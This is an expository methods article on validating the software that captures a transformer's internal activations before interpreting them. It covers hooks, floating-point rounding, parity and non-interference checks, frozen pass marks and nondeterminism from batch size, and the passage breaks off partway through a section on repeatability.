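# Validating tools that read a neural network's internal activations before interpreting the readings

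## What is measured inside a network, and why the tools need checking first

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, using constants (the weights) set during training. An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the network computes at one of its layers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its activations and weights. Researchers hope to use these explanations to monitor, steer and correct AI systems, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys their progress.

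The software used in this work takes activations from a running model, often computes further quantities from them, and gives the researcher a number to interpret. Faulty software rarely stops with an error. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes six measurement failures from a research programme on how language models refuse harmful requests, each of which had produced a plausible number. One involved a calculation that divides an internal quantity among the parts of the model that produce it. The parts should have summed to the whole, a ratio of 1.0, but the ratio was 3.05. The programme's check let this figure pass because it rejected only ratios below 0.90. The evidence comes from one small programme and four open models, and each failure was established on only one or two of them. It includes only failures that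 someone caught, so it does not show how common such failures are.

### From tokens to logits

Most current AI assistants run on transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with a learned vector for each token. That vector begins the residual stream: the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block (or MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. If $x$ is the residual stream entering a layer, the usual arrangement is

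$$\tilde{x} = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}_1(x)), \qquad x' = \tilde{x} + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}_2(\tilde{x}))$$

and $x'$ goes on to the next layer. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), a study of how models represent emotion, uses this arrangement and measures the stream at $\tilde{x}$ and at $x'$, straight after each addition. A phrase like "the residual stream at layer 12" could mean $x$, $\tilde{x}$ or $x'$, and those are three different vectors.

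An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. At every position a head multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key, divided by the square root of the head's vector length, gives a score for that pair. A function called softmax turns a position's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, so that scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The head adds up the values in those proportions, and a further matrix, the output projection, brings the mixture back to the width of the residual stream. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, with queries $Q$, keys $K$, values $V$ and output projection $W_O$, a head computes

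$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \Delta h = W_O V A^\top$$

and adds $\Delta h$ to the stream. In models that write from left to right, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. Mistral-7B, a small open model, has 32 layers of 32 heads, which makes 1,024 separate tables of attention weights for a single input.

The feed-forward block multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix that makes it longer, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that restores the original length. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, the model's final scores for each possible next token. Another softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, from which the next token is drawn (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025).

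Since every block only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the starting vectors plus everything the blocks have added so far. Researchers rely heavily on this sum to split a model's internal state into contributions from single heads and blocks. Barez and colleagues leave normalisation out of their formulas to keep them readable, which is fair in a survey, but a tool that leaves it out can give wrong readings. In the common version, RMSNorm, the model divides each entry by the root mean square of the whole vector and multiplies the result by a learned gain. With a gain of one, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0.85, 1.13). Models differ in where they normalise. The OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 families normalise the output of each block before adding it to the stream, and the ratio of 3.05 came from a calculation that skipped that step.

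### What researchers infer from an activation

The simplest inference is about a single neuron, which is one entry of an activation vector. Barez and colleagues give the example of an entry that is large whenever the token is "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when someone changes it by hand. Few neurons are this specific, and many respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore now look more often for directions, which are fixed vectors $\phi$ whose dot product with the activation, $\phi^\top h$, roughly measures how strongly a concept is present. They also train probes, small classifiers that take an activation as input and predict a fact about the text or what the model will do next.

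Two papers from 2026 use a model's activations to predict the outcome of its reasoning before it finishes. *Therefore I am. I Think* uses the residual stream at points before and during a model's written reasoning to try to predict whether the model will end by calling an external tool. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses a probe on the activations from the first reasoning step to predict whether the whole solution will be correct. The probe scores 0.787, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking, which is 98% of its score when given the full reasoning. On a second model, DS-R1-7B, the first-step score is 0.686.

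### Two routes to the activations

A researcher who wants these numbers can go to the original model or rebuild it.

Reading activations from the original model requires hooks. A hook is a function that runs whenever the part of the model it is attached to runs, and it can read or change that part's values. In PyTorch, the software library behind most open models, a forward hook receives the part itself, its input and its output. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, the output stays the same if the hook returns nothing, but any value the hook returns replaces it. A stray return statement in a hook meant only for measurement can therefore change what the model computes. By default, the hook also doesn't receive any input that the program passes by name instead of by position.

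Hooks leave the arithmetic to the original code, which is their great advantage. Their main weakness is that the researcher must know exactly where each value sits in code that other people wrote for other purposes and keep changing. In *nnterp*, a paper on a library that gives hooks uniform names, Dumas (2025) points out that the layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in LLaMA. In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, Qwen and Llama layers began returning a single array instead of a bundle of several items, and many interpretability experiments went wrong without any error message.

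Hooks on whole parts also expose only each part's inputs and outputs, which makes attention weights hard to read because they exist only midway through the block. Fused attention does everything in one optimised operation that hides the weights. A researcher who wants them usually has to switch the model to eager attention, which computes them step by step and exposes them, but this changes the arithmetic slightly.

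The other route is to rewrite the model with an access point at every intermediate value and the same names across architectures, as the library TransformerLens does. This is convenient, but someone has to code each architecture by hand, and the new program can introduce small numerical differences from the original. A finding about the rewritten model carries over to the original only if the two agree. The original implementation, with stated weights and settings, serves as the reference model for that comparison.

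Some tools mix the two routes. navi-SAD, a tool from a small research project called Project Navi, replaces the attention code of Mistral-7B with a word-for-word copy with three added points for capturing values. Project Navi's *Adapter Discipline* ties the copy to one version of the Transformers library and requires a fresh check after any change to the upstream code. The copy avoids most of the risk of a rewrite, but it works with only one model and one library version.

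Even a hook in the right place can record a slightly different computation from the one being studied. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, fast serving software generates the text, and the hooks capture activations in a later pass over the finished text. Because no position depends on later ones, the later pass should in theory reproduce exactly the vectors the model computed while writing, but on a real processor they match only up to rounding.

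### Number formats and rounding

Computers store these numbers in a fixed number of bits, divided between an exponent, which sets the range, and a fraction, which sets the precision.

| Format | Exponent bits | Stored fraction bits | Largest value | Largest relative error in rounding one number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 11 | 52 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 2⁻⁵³, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| float32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻²⁴, about 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
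| float16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 2⁻¹¹, about 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻⁸, about 3.9 × 10⁻³ |

The error bounds for float64, float32 and bfloat16 follow *BF16 Component-Product Emulation of FP32 and FP64 GEMM on Intel AMX* (2026), and the one for float16 follows *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026). Language models commonly run in bfloat16, which has the range of float32 but far less precision. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show that float32 stores 1.00012 to within 0.00000005, while float16 and bfloat16 both round it to 1. Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of addition. In an example from *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 in float16 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives a total of 0, because −65,503 is rounded to −65,504.

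Two correct programs can therefore disagree. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* compares eager with fused attention and finds that in float32 every logit agrees to within 0.0001. In bfloat16 the largest logit difference averages 2.08, enough to change the model's top-ranked next token on 8% of prompts. A researcher who sees a similar gap between a tool and its model cannot tell from its size alone whether the tool is broken. Repeating the comparison in float32 usually helps, because a gap caused by rounding should almost disappear, while a wrong formula will still give wrong results.

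### A valid reading and a valid interpretation

There are three separate questions to ask about a reading: whether the tool computed the quantity it reports, whether repeating the measurement gives the same result, and whether the result means what the researcher thinks it means.

The probe in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* could have received input from the wrong layer or token, which is a fault of correctness. The same text could also have given different activations on a second run, which is a fault of repeatability. Even if neither happened and the score of 0.787 is right, it does not show that the model knows it is about to fail and carries on regardless, as the word "awareness" in the title might suggest. The paper concludes that the signal predicts failure without causing it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues,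 2025) makes the general point that probes detect correlations in activations, which need not be the variables the model actually uses. Improving the hook that records the activations would not show whether the model uses what the probe detects.

Repeatability doesn't guarantee meaning either. The methods website Mechanistic Validity gives the example of a probe that returns an accuracy of 0.85 every time. The probe is consistently extracting something, but it may not be the variable in the researcher's claim. Checks on a tool can establish whether it is correct and repeatable. They can also provide some evidence of what its readings mean through positive controls, which are cases where the effect is known to be present, so a working tool must detect it. To establish more about meaning, the researcher needs experiments on the model itself.

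### The comparison with a laboratory assay

Similarly, before blood samples from a drug trial count as evidence about the drug, the laboratory has to validate its assay, the procedure that measures how much of the drug is in the blood. Under ICH's *Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* (2022), a guideline shared by drug regulators in several regions, the laboratory describes the procedure and its validation in writing beforehand. It then runs tests, including for accuracy, precision, carry-over from one sample into the next, and whether injecting a sample again gives the same result. It also runs blank samples from at least six sources, in which interfering substances may produce no more than 20% of the signal that the drug gives at the lowest concentration the assay can quantify. These tests don't show whether the drug works. Mechanistic Validity draws the same comparison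 and notes that a failed assay still produces numbers. Nobody could judge the drug from those numbers.

Wearable medical sensors are an even closer comparison, because software turns the sensor's signal into the result. In *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020) test a motion sensor on a shaking bench whose acceleration they know, then test the algorithm that turns motion into a step count, and only then ask whether the step count reflects anything about a patient's health. The same order applies to a neural network, where the hook should be tested first, then the calculation that recomputes a quantity from activations, and only then whether that quantity supports a claim about why a model refuses a request.

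A patient cannot both take a drug and not take it on the same morning, but a researcher can run a network on the same input with and without the tool and compare every number. Sharkey and colleagues describe this degree of access and control as impossible in biological systems. It allows much stricter standards. An assay may tolerate 20% interference, but a researcher can require that a hook change nothing. However, Yuan and colleagues got different answers from the same model and prompt just by changing the batch size or the number or type of processors, so an exact rerun requires the same machine and settings as well as the same input.

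The laboratory has two other advantages over the interpretability researcher. Testing a blood sample can't disturb the body it came from, but a hook runs inside the computation it measures and can change it. A chemist can also buy a reference sample of the drug with a certificate of purity. The researcher has an equally good reference for a raw activation, which is the original model's own value, but has no certified reference for a concept such as "refusal".

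### Why the checks come in stages

In each check, the researcher compares two sets of numbers and attributes any difference to one cause, which is justified only if earlier checks have ruled out the others. The first check is repeatability, whether the model gives the same numbers again without any tool. The second is non-interference, whether the output is the same with and without the tool. The researcher then confirms that the tool reads the intended values, and tests for parity, whether a rewritten or recomputed quantity matches the model's own within a stated error. The next check is stability, how little a reading changes across runs, machines, seeds and reasonable analysis choices. Finally, the researcher tests the tool on cases with known answers. Every check needs a pass threshold fixed in advance.

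Suppose a researcher uses hooks to capture an attention block's queries, keys and values, recomputes the block's output from them, and gets a result that differs from the model's by 3%. The formula may be wrong, the model may have varied between the two runs, or the hook may have altered a value or captured the queries at the wrong point in the calculation. If the earlier checks ruled out the other causes, only the formula is left to examine. If the researcher skipped those checks, any of these faults could be the cause, and two of them may partly cancel, leaving a difference small enough to be mistaken for rounding error.

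navi-SAD follows this order. Project Navi's *Gate 0* first has the model generate text twice without the tool and requires identical tokens, because a comparison with and without the tool has no baseline until the plain model agrees with itself. Under the rules in Project Navi's *Gate Discipline*, a failure of non-interference halts all later work. That is the practice of one small project testing on one model, and the case for it rests on the logic more than on any track record.

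The last check, which tests the tool on known answers, is not enough on its own because easy cases can hide a fault. Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so neighbouring layers often hold much the same information. A tool that reads layer 13 and labels it layer 12 may therefore still detect a strong effect that the researcher planted.

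## Planning the checks: order, measures of error and pass marks

A researcher who chooses a pass mark after seeing the error can always choose one that the tool meets. The researcher therefore has to write the plan for the checks before running the first comparison, and keep it in a form that nobody can edit afterwards without leaving a record.

### Writing the plan down

*Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) shows how strict such a plan can be. Xun studied a small transformer (25.7 million parameters) whose activations hold information about cause and effect that the model fails to use, and tried to bring that information into its answers. Before producing each set of data, Xun recorded the thresholds, test cases, random seeds and statistics in a file, along with the exact sentences the paper would print under each outcome. Xun then archived the file with its hash, a short string that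 changes if anyone alters the file. The rules allowed Xun to amend the plan only before producing the data the amendment governed, and never to lower a threshold.

The first three checks all failed. Xun had required a measurable effect in at least 25 of 50 test cases and found one in 11. A measure of similarity between two sets of activations had to reach 0.7 but was between 0.061 and 0.068. A probe scored 0.366 on the worst group of cases left out of its training, where guessing would score 0.5. None of these results was close to passing, so fixing the thresholds in advance mattered less here than fixing the wording, which committed Xun to reporting the failures. A hash shows that the file has not changed, but it shows when the file existed only if someone outside the project holds a dated copy.

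Few projects can decide everything in advance, but readers can still judge the results if the researcher labels each analysis honestly. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of how models hold intermediate values, uses four labels. A "pre-registered" analysis had its thresholds frozen before the run. A "rule before running" analysis was thought of after the main results, but its rule for interpreting the outcome was set before the outcome was known. An "exploratory" analysis had its decision rule in the code before the data arrived, but no frozen plan. A "pilot" was used to choose a design and had no decision rule.

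For every check, the plan needs to name the quantity, the inputs, the two sets of numbers to compare, the measure of error, the pass mark and what happens after a failure. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* adds an earlier step, which is that researchers should define what they are looking for before they choose instruments. If they name a component after whatever the tool finds, no result could show that they were wrong.

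The plan should also set the order in which the researcher reads the results. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026), a preregistered study of language models that write programs, checks whether a run executed as planned before testing whether it supports the hypothesis, because a corrupted run can give numbers that look like a null result. One stage of the study passed all 13 of its validity checks. The other passed 12, because a timeout led to three repeated runs where the plan allowed a single attempt. The study reports the failed check even though all 320 samples were valid.

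### The order of checks

Two published sequences of checks are useful for comparison. navi-SAD has four "gates", Project Navi's word for a check that every record must pass. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), a guide to running and evaluating language models, arranges experiments in six stages by dependency. At Stage 0 the researcher confirms that the software runs, the processor is present and the outputs are not empty, because a failure there is not evidence about the model. Stage 1 covers how the evaluation turns text into a score, and Stage 2 covers changes in the arithmetic. The later stages cover speed, long inputs and specialised uses.

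The table lists the order of checks for tools that read activations, along with their measures of error and pass marks. A noise band is the range of differences between repeated runs that should be equivalent. A matched null is the range of readings from random or shuffled cases that share the real data's basic statistics.

| Check | What the researcher compares | Usual pass mark | Nearest step in navi-SAD | Nearest step in Verma |
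|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Two runs of the plain model | Exact equality, or a measured noise band | First part of Gate 0 | Stage 2 |
| Non-interference | The model with and without the tool | Exact equality | Gate 0 | None |
| Correct capture | Captured values and the intended values | Exact equality, with nothing missing | Diagnostics within Gate 1 | None |
| Parity of a rewritten model | Rewritten model and reference model | Stated error | Gate 0, for the copied attention code | None |
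| Parity of recomputed quantities | Recomputed values and the model's own | Stated error | Gate 1 | None |
| Stability | Readings across runs, machines, seeds and analysis choices | Effect larger than the noise band | None | Stage 2, in part |
| Known answers | Positive controls and matched nulls | Controls clear of the nulls | Gate 3, in progress | None |

navi-SAD's Gate 2 is missing from the table because it tests something else. Project Navi calls it memory stability: over 50 generations, the memory in use on the graphics processor (GPU) did not vary and ordinary memory grew by 0.7 MiB, against limits of 16 and 128 MiB. This is worth knowing before a long run, since a tool that keeps every captured array will eventually crash. But a tool can use memory perfectly and still give different readings on a different machine.

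Verma puts repeatability after the evaluation controls, which makes sense for benchmark scores. The worst fault the book describes is a limit on answer length. Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on a mathematics benchmark with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Repeating the run would not expose this problem, because the answers would be truncated every time. For activations, repeatability has to come first, since the later checks compare one run with another. Verma has no check for non-interference because the book deals with the model's output and uses no tool inside the model.

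navi-SAD has not finished its own sequence. Project Navi's *navi-SAD* (2026), the tool's status page, dates the passes at Gates 0, 1 and 2 to 24 March 2026. A day later the project published pilot findings and redesigned Gate 3, the known-answer test. Redesigning a test after a pilot is legitimate if the new criteria precede the new data. The pilot findings themselves, however, came from a tool that had passed its checks on arithmetic and had yet to pass any check on what its readings mean.

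### Four measures of error

Let $a$ be the vector from the tool and $b$ the vector from the reference, with entries $a_i$ and $b_i$. The strictest comparison is exact equality, $a_i = b_i$ for every $i$. It suits two runs of the same code on the same machine, and Project Navi applies it at Gate 0 to both tokens and logits. Comparing only tokens would be a weaker check. Modular's *Logit comparison* points out that two models can produce the same token from different logits.

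When some rounding error is unavoidable, three other measures are common:

$$\text{maximum absolute difference} = \max_i |a_i - b_i|$$

$$\text{relative L2 error} = \frac{\lVert a-b\rVert_2}{\lVert b\rVert_2}, \qquad \text{cosine similarity} = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert_2\,\lVert b\rVert_2}$$

Here $\lVert b\rVert_2$ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Project Navi adds $10^{-12}$ to the denominator of the relative L2 error to avoid dividing by zero when the vector is all zeros. The maximum absolute difference depends on the scale of the entries. A difference of 0.01 is trivial if the entries are near 100 but large if they are near 0.01. Relative L2 error corrects for scale, and cosine similarity measures only how closely the directions of the two vectors match.

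Suppose the reference is $b = (3, 4)$, which has length 5.

| Tool's vector | Fault | Maximum absolute difference | Relative L2 error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.03, 4.04) | 1% too long | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1 |
| (9, 12) | Three times too long | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| (−3, −4) | Wrong sign | 8 | 2 | −1 |
| (4, 3) | Entries swapped | 1 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

The tripled vector has a cosine of 1, although its error is twice the length of the reference. A tool makes this kind of mistake if it leaves out the division in RMSNorm, because that division scales every entry of a vector by the same number. In Reblitz-Richardson's programme, skipping the normalisation step produced the ratio of 3.05. A cosine check cannot detect the missing division, however strict its threshold. The relative L2 error detects it, but is 2 for both the tripled vector and a vector with the wrong sign. The cosine distinguishes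 these two faults because it is −1 when the sign is wrong.

A cosine close to 1 can also correspond to a sizeable error. For two vectors of equal length, the relative L2 error is $\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$, so a cosine of 0.999 means an error of 4.5%. Modular suggests 0.999 as a limit when comparing the logits of two implementations, and tells users to decide what counts as significant. That limit may be good enough for serving text, but a researcher looking for a 2% effect in the activations would need a much tighter one.

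Large entries dominate relative L2 error, so it can hide errors in small ones. Suppose a vector has one entry of 1,000 and 99 entries of 1. If the tool returns 0 for one of the small entries, that entry is completely wrong, but the relative L2 error is only 0.001 and the cosine is 0.9999995. Real models have similarly dominant entries. Reblitz-Richardson found a single entry that accounts for 32% of the variance in Llama-3.1's residual stream, and one in Qwen that accounts for 59%. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, a system for verifying that a remote computer ran the promised model, avoid the problem by dividing each entry's error by that entry's size. They then record the spread of errors from the 1st percentile to the 100th.

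For logits, researchers often want to know how far the probabilities have moved. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this as $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the reference's and the tool's probabilities, and is zero when they match. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the divergence stays at zero even though the maximum absolute difference rises. Modular gives 0.01 as a typical upper limit for the divergence at the worst position in a text.

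### Calibrate once, then freeze

Every measure except exact equality needs a numerical tolerance, which can rarely be derived from theory. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), a study of probes that detect harmful inputs, describes its numerical cutoffs as operational choices unless it gives a derivation.

Project Navi chooses its error measures before writing the code, runs the finished tool once to see how large the errors are, and sets the pass marks a little above the largest. After that, nobody may relax the marks. The project applied this method to attention outputs that navi-SAD recomputes from captured queries, keys and values. A single pass through Mistral-7B, with three prompt shapes and several lengths, gave 70 records for each of 32 layers, or 2,240 in all.

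| Measure | Worst value in calibration | Headroom | Frozen pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1 − 0.00000131 | About 3 times the shortfall from 1 | At least 0.999996 |
| Relative L2 error | 0.00184 | About 1.5 times the error | At most 0.002759 |

For the cosine, the distance below 1 is 3 × 0.00000131 = 0.00000393, which rounds to 0.000004. For the relative L2 error, the value is 1.5 × 0.00184 = 0.00276.

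Every record that meets the relative L2 mark also meets the cosine mark, so the cosine mark adds no protection. A vector whose relative L2 error is $e$ must have a cosine of at least $\sqrt{1-e^2}$, which is 0.9999962 when $e = 0.002759$. The cosine can still help to locate a fault.

The evidence for the pass at Gate 1 is also weaker than its size suggests. Project Navi lists 2,240 records as the evidence, the same number that the calibration produced. If they are the same records, the tool was certain to pass, because the marks were set above the worst error in those records. It would be almost certain to pass a rerun on the same prompts too. The marks test the tool only when it runs on new prompts, new software or a new machine.

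The more serious weakness is that if the tool already has a bug during calibration, the pass mark will be loose enough to accept it. Suppose a mistake in the formula makes every recomputed output wrong by 2%. Calibration finds a worst error of about 0.02, headroom of 1.5 raises the mark to 0.03, and the faulty tool passes from then on, even if the mark is frozen. A user of Modular's software raised the same difficulty in a forum question, *Model Correctness Check*. The user understood the company's tolerances to be observed differences plus a margin of perhaps 20–30%. These would show if a model later got worse, but the user wanted to know how to tell whether a newly added model was right.

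The pass mark has to come from outside the calibration, and the number format gives a rough one. A worst error of 0.00184 is smaller than the error bfloat16 can introduce by rounding a single number, but in float32 it would almost certainly mean a bug.

A better test raises the precision beyond float32. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* advises running both sides of the comparison in float64, where a rounding difference should be about eight orders of magnitude smaller than in float32. This takes more memory, since the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes in bfloat16 and 56 in float64. The guide also gives limits on the difference that don't depend on the tool under test: below 0.01 in bfloat16 with eager attention, and below 0.0005 in float32 with fused attention.

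Yao and colleagues combine calibration with a bound from theory. To calibrate, they ran each model on several types of GPU with 50 inputs, took the largest disagreement for each operation and tripled it. In a test on 1,000 inputs, no honest run then exceeded the limits. Every GPU ran the same program, however, so a mistake in that program would not have shown up as a disagreement. The theoretical bound doesn't have this problem. If a computer adds $n$ numbers $x_i$ one at a time, the error in the total is at most

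$$\gamma_{n-1}\sum_i |x_i|, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{ku}{1-ku}$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error in rounding one number. For 4,096 numbers in float32, $\gamma$ is about 0.00024. A version that allows for rounding errors partly cancelling, and holds with at least 99.93% probability, gives about 0.000015.

These bounds are too loose to use as pass marks. For transformers, the calibrated thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter, so a researcher who relied on the bounds would miss many real faults. The bounds are more useful as upper limits during calibration. If the worst error in a single operation exceeds its bound, rounding alone can't explain it, and the researcher should look for a bug before setting a pass mark.

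The rule against relaxing a mark also needs an exception for marks that turn out to be badly designed. Reblitz-Richardson's programme at first required activations to score at least 30 on a measure of how many independent directions they vary in. With 64 samples that score cannot exceed 63, and sound positions scored 22 to 29 and failed. The programme replaced the fixed number with a comparison against shuffled data. It also replaced its one-sided limit of 0.90 on the reconstruction ratio with a band from 0.90 to 1.10. Readers could suspect that either mark was changed just to get a pass, so it matters that the programme dated each amendment and kept the old numbers beside their replacements.

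### Pass marks, diagnostics and missing data

A pass mark determines whether work continues, and Project Navi requires every record to meet it. Applying the pass mark to the average error would be a much weaker check. If one layer of 32 is wrong by 5% and the others by 0.05%, the average error is about 0.2%, which is within navi-SAD's limit of 0.2759%, although every record from the bad layer is far outside it.

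Diagnostics help researchers find the cause of a failure and have no pass mark. navi-SAD reports three for its parity check: the maximum absolute error in each record, the average cosine in each layer, and the cosine between the recomputed and native attention results just before the output projection. If parity fails but that last cosine is near 1, the fault probably lies in the steps that merge the heads and apply the projection. This is only a hint, because an earlier scaling error would also leave the cosine near 1. Researchers should not set a pass mark for a diagnostic after seeing its value, because with enough diagnostics, at least one is likely to look good.

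Missing data should stop the program. navi-SAD raises an error if a generation step or a layer is absent, and never fills the gap with zeros. Filling it with zeros is dangerous because the result looks normal. If 32 layers each give a reading of 0.40 and the program counts a missing one as zero, the average falls to 0.3875. A researcher comparing two prompts could easily mistake that 3% drop for an effect of the prompt. Verma applies a similar rule to records of the run, and would fail any run whose record lacks a required field.

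How the comparison is written also matters. A calculation that breaks down often returns NaN ("not a number"), and in nearly all programming languages, testing whether NaN is greater than a limit returns false. A check written as "stop if the error exceeds the limit" therefore lets NaN through, while one written as "continue only if the error is within the limit" stops it. A skipped test shouldn't count as a pass either. Project Navi's gate tests need the actual model and a GPU, so on a machine without a GPU they should be recorded as "not run", and work that depends on them has to wait.

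### What a pass covers, and when to repeat it

A pass applies only to the conditions of the test, so the researcher has to state those conditions. Many papers leave them out. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues that found 9,018 papers in which researchers ran language models on their own machines. Of the papers that released no code, only about 36% named the software that ran the model. Changing that software alone moved one model's score on a mathematics benchmark by up to 16.6 percentage points.

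| Item | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, fixed revision and tokenizer revision | A label such as "main" may point to different files next month |
| Number format | Format of the weights, activations and cache, and of the comparison itself | A tolerance for bfloat16 can hide a bug in float32 |
| Attention | Eager or fused, and which version | The arithmetic and the available values differ |
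| Cache | On or off | The model follows a different path through the code |
| Hardware | Type and number of processors, and driver version | Sums may run in a different order |
| Libraries | Exact versions | Names, argument order and output formats change |
| Inputs | Prompt types, lengths and batch size | Errors may be larger on inputs nobody tested |

The key-value cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Project Navi's parity check stops if the cache is on, because the project has validated parity only with the cache off. The check's result therefore doesn't extend to ordinary text generation, which normally uses the cache.

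Verma recommends creating this record before the run starts, because someone who reconstructs it later may miss the setting that changed the result. Verma also recommends rejecting any run that has a movable label instead of a fixed revision. The book does not fully meet this standard, because it omits the fixed revisions and checksums of its own models.

navi-SAD enforces part of its scope in code. When a user installs the tool into a model, a guard checks the version of Hugging Face's Transformers library and refuses anything outside 4.57.0 up to, but not including, 4.58.0. The limits are narrow for good reason, since version 4.54 had changed what some layers return. The guard also makes up for a looser setting elsewhere. Project Navi describes the library as pinned at "~=4.57", but under Python's rules for version numbers that expression accepts 4.58 and everything after it up to version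 5. Attention gets a stricter test. The tool confirms on every forward pass that the model is using eager attention, because someone could change the setting after installation.

After any change to the upstream code, Project Navi's rule is to copy the attention code again, mark the capture points again and rerun Gate 0. The parity check at Gate 1 should be rerun too, because it may catch a misplaced capture point. Gate 0 would miss that mistake, since it tests only the model's output, which a misplaced capture point does not change. A new type of processor requires repeating the checks from repeatability onwards, and much longer prompts require at least a new parity check against the frozen marks.

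TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verification` module keeps verification records that can be revoked. Each record holds the model's name and architecture, the date, who ran the verification and the TransformerLens version. If someone finds a fault, the function `invalidate()` marks the model's latest record as invalid and stores the reason. This is better than deleting the record, because other researchers can see that an earlier pass no longer stands, and why. But the function marks only the latest record, so an older one for the same model still counts until someone revokes it too. The records also have no dedicated fields for the model's revision, the number format, the processor or the Transformers version.

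TransformerLens can retest models that have already passed, through an option in its *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models* module, but someone has to decide to do it. navi-SAD's guard stops the program automatically, which makes it safer against the changes that Project Navi foresaw. The guard offers no protection if the original check was faulty, and in that case a project needs a record it can revoke.

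## Does the model give the same numbers twice without the tool?

The researcher first runs the model twice on the same input without the tool. If these runs differ, a difference between runs with and without the tool does not show that the tool caused it.

Two runs without the tool often don't match exactly, even though the weights stay the same and the formulas contain no randomness once training is over. Most of the causes change the order in which the computer adds numbers.

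### Why the order of addition changes

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition in float32 as well as in float16. In float32, (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 is 1, but 10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) is 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab added four numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the exact sum is zero.

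A transformer adds up thousands of products to get a single entry of a vector. Most kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU, add their subtotals in a fixed order. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same answer each time. The lab quotes and disputes a passage in which Yuan and colleagues give a common explanation for varying results, that a GPU's cores finish at different times and their results are added to the total as they arrive. Kernels that use atomic addition do work this way, but a language model rarely needs them when it is only processing text.

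Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whether many models give the same numbers on repeated runs. The runs matched bit for bit, even without special settings for determinism, whenever the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and division of work between GPUs stayed the same. The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers. One compressed version of Qwen3-8B gave different results on every run with a kernel that uses atomic addition, but identical results with another kernel.

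When two plain runs differ, then, the likeliest cause is a condition that changed without the researcher noticing.

### Conditions that change the numbers

Batch size, the number of texts the model processes together, is the condition most likely to change unnoticed. With many texts, a kernel can give each core whole sums to compute. With few, it may split one sum between several cores and combine their subtotals, which changes the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a matrix of 2,048 rows by another matrix, then multiplied the first row alone, and the two answers for that row differed by up to 1,669. The absolute values of the terms in each sum total about two billion, so the difference is less than one part in a million of that total.

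On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests. The lab asked Qwen3-235B the same question 1,000 times with greedy decoding, which always chooses the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which keep the order of addition the same at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

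A test at one or two batch sizes can easily miss the problem. In Verma's test of one prompt on Qwen3-8B, a batch of 8 changed the text from token 58 onward, but batches of 32 and 128 gave the same text as running the prompt alone. The difference did not recur when Verma repeated the test five times. Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results, and that batch size stopped mattering for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

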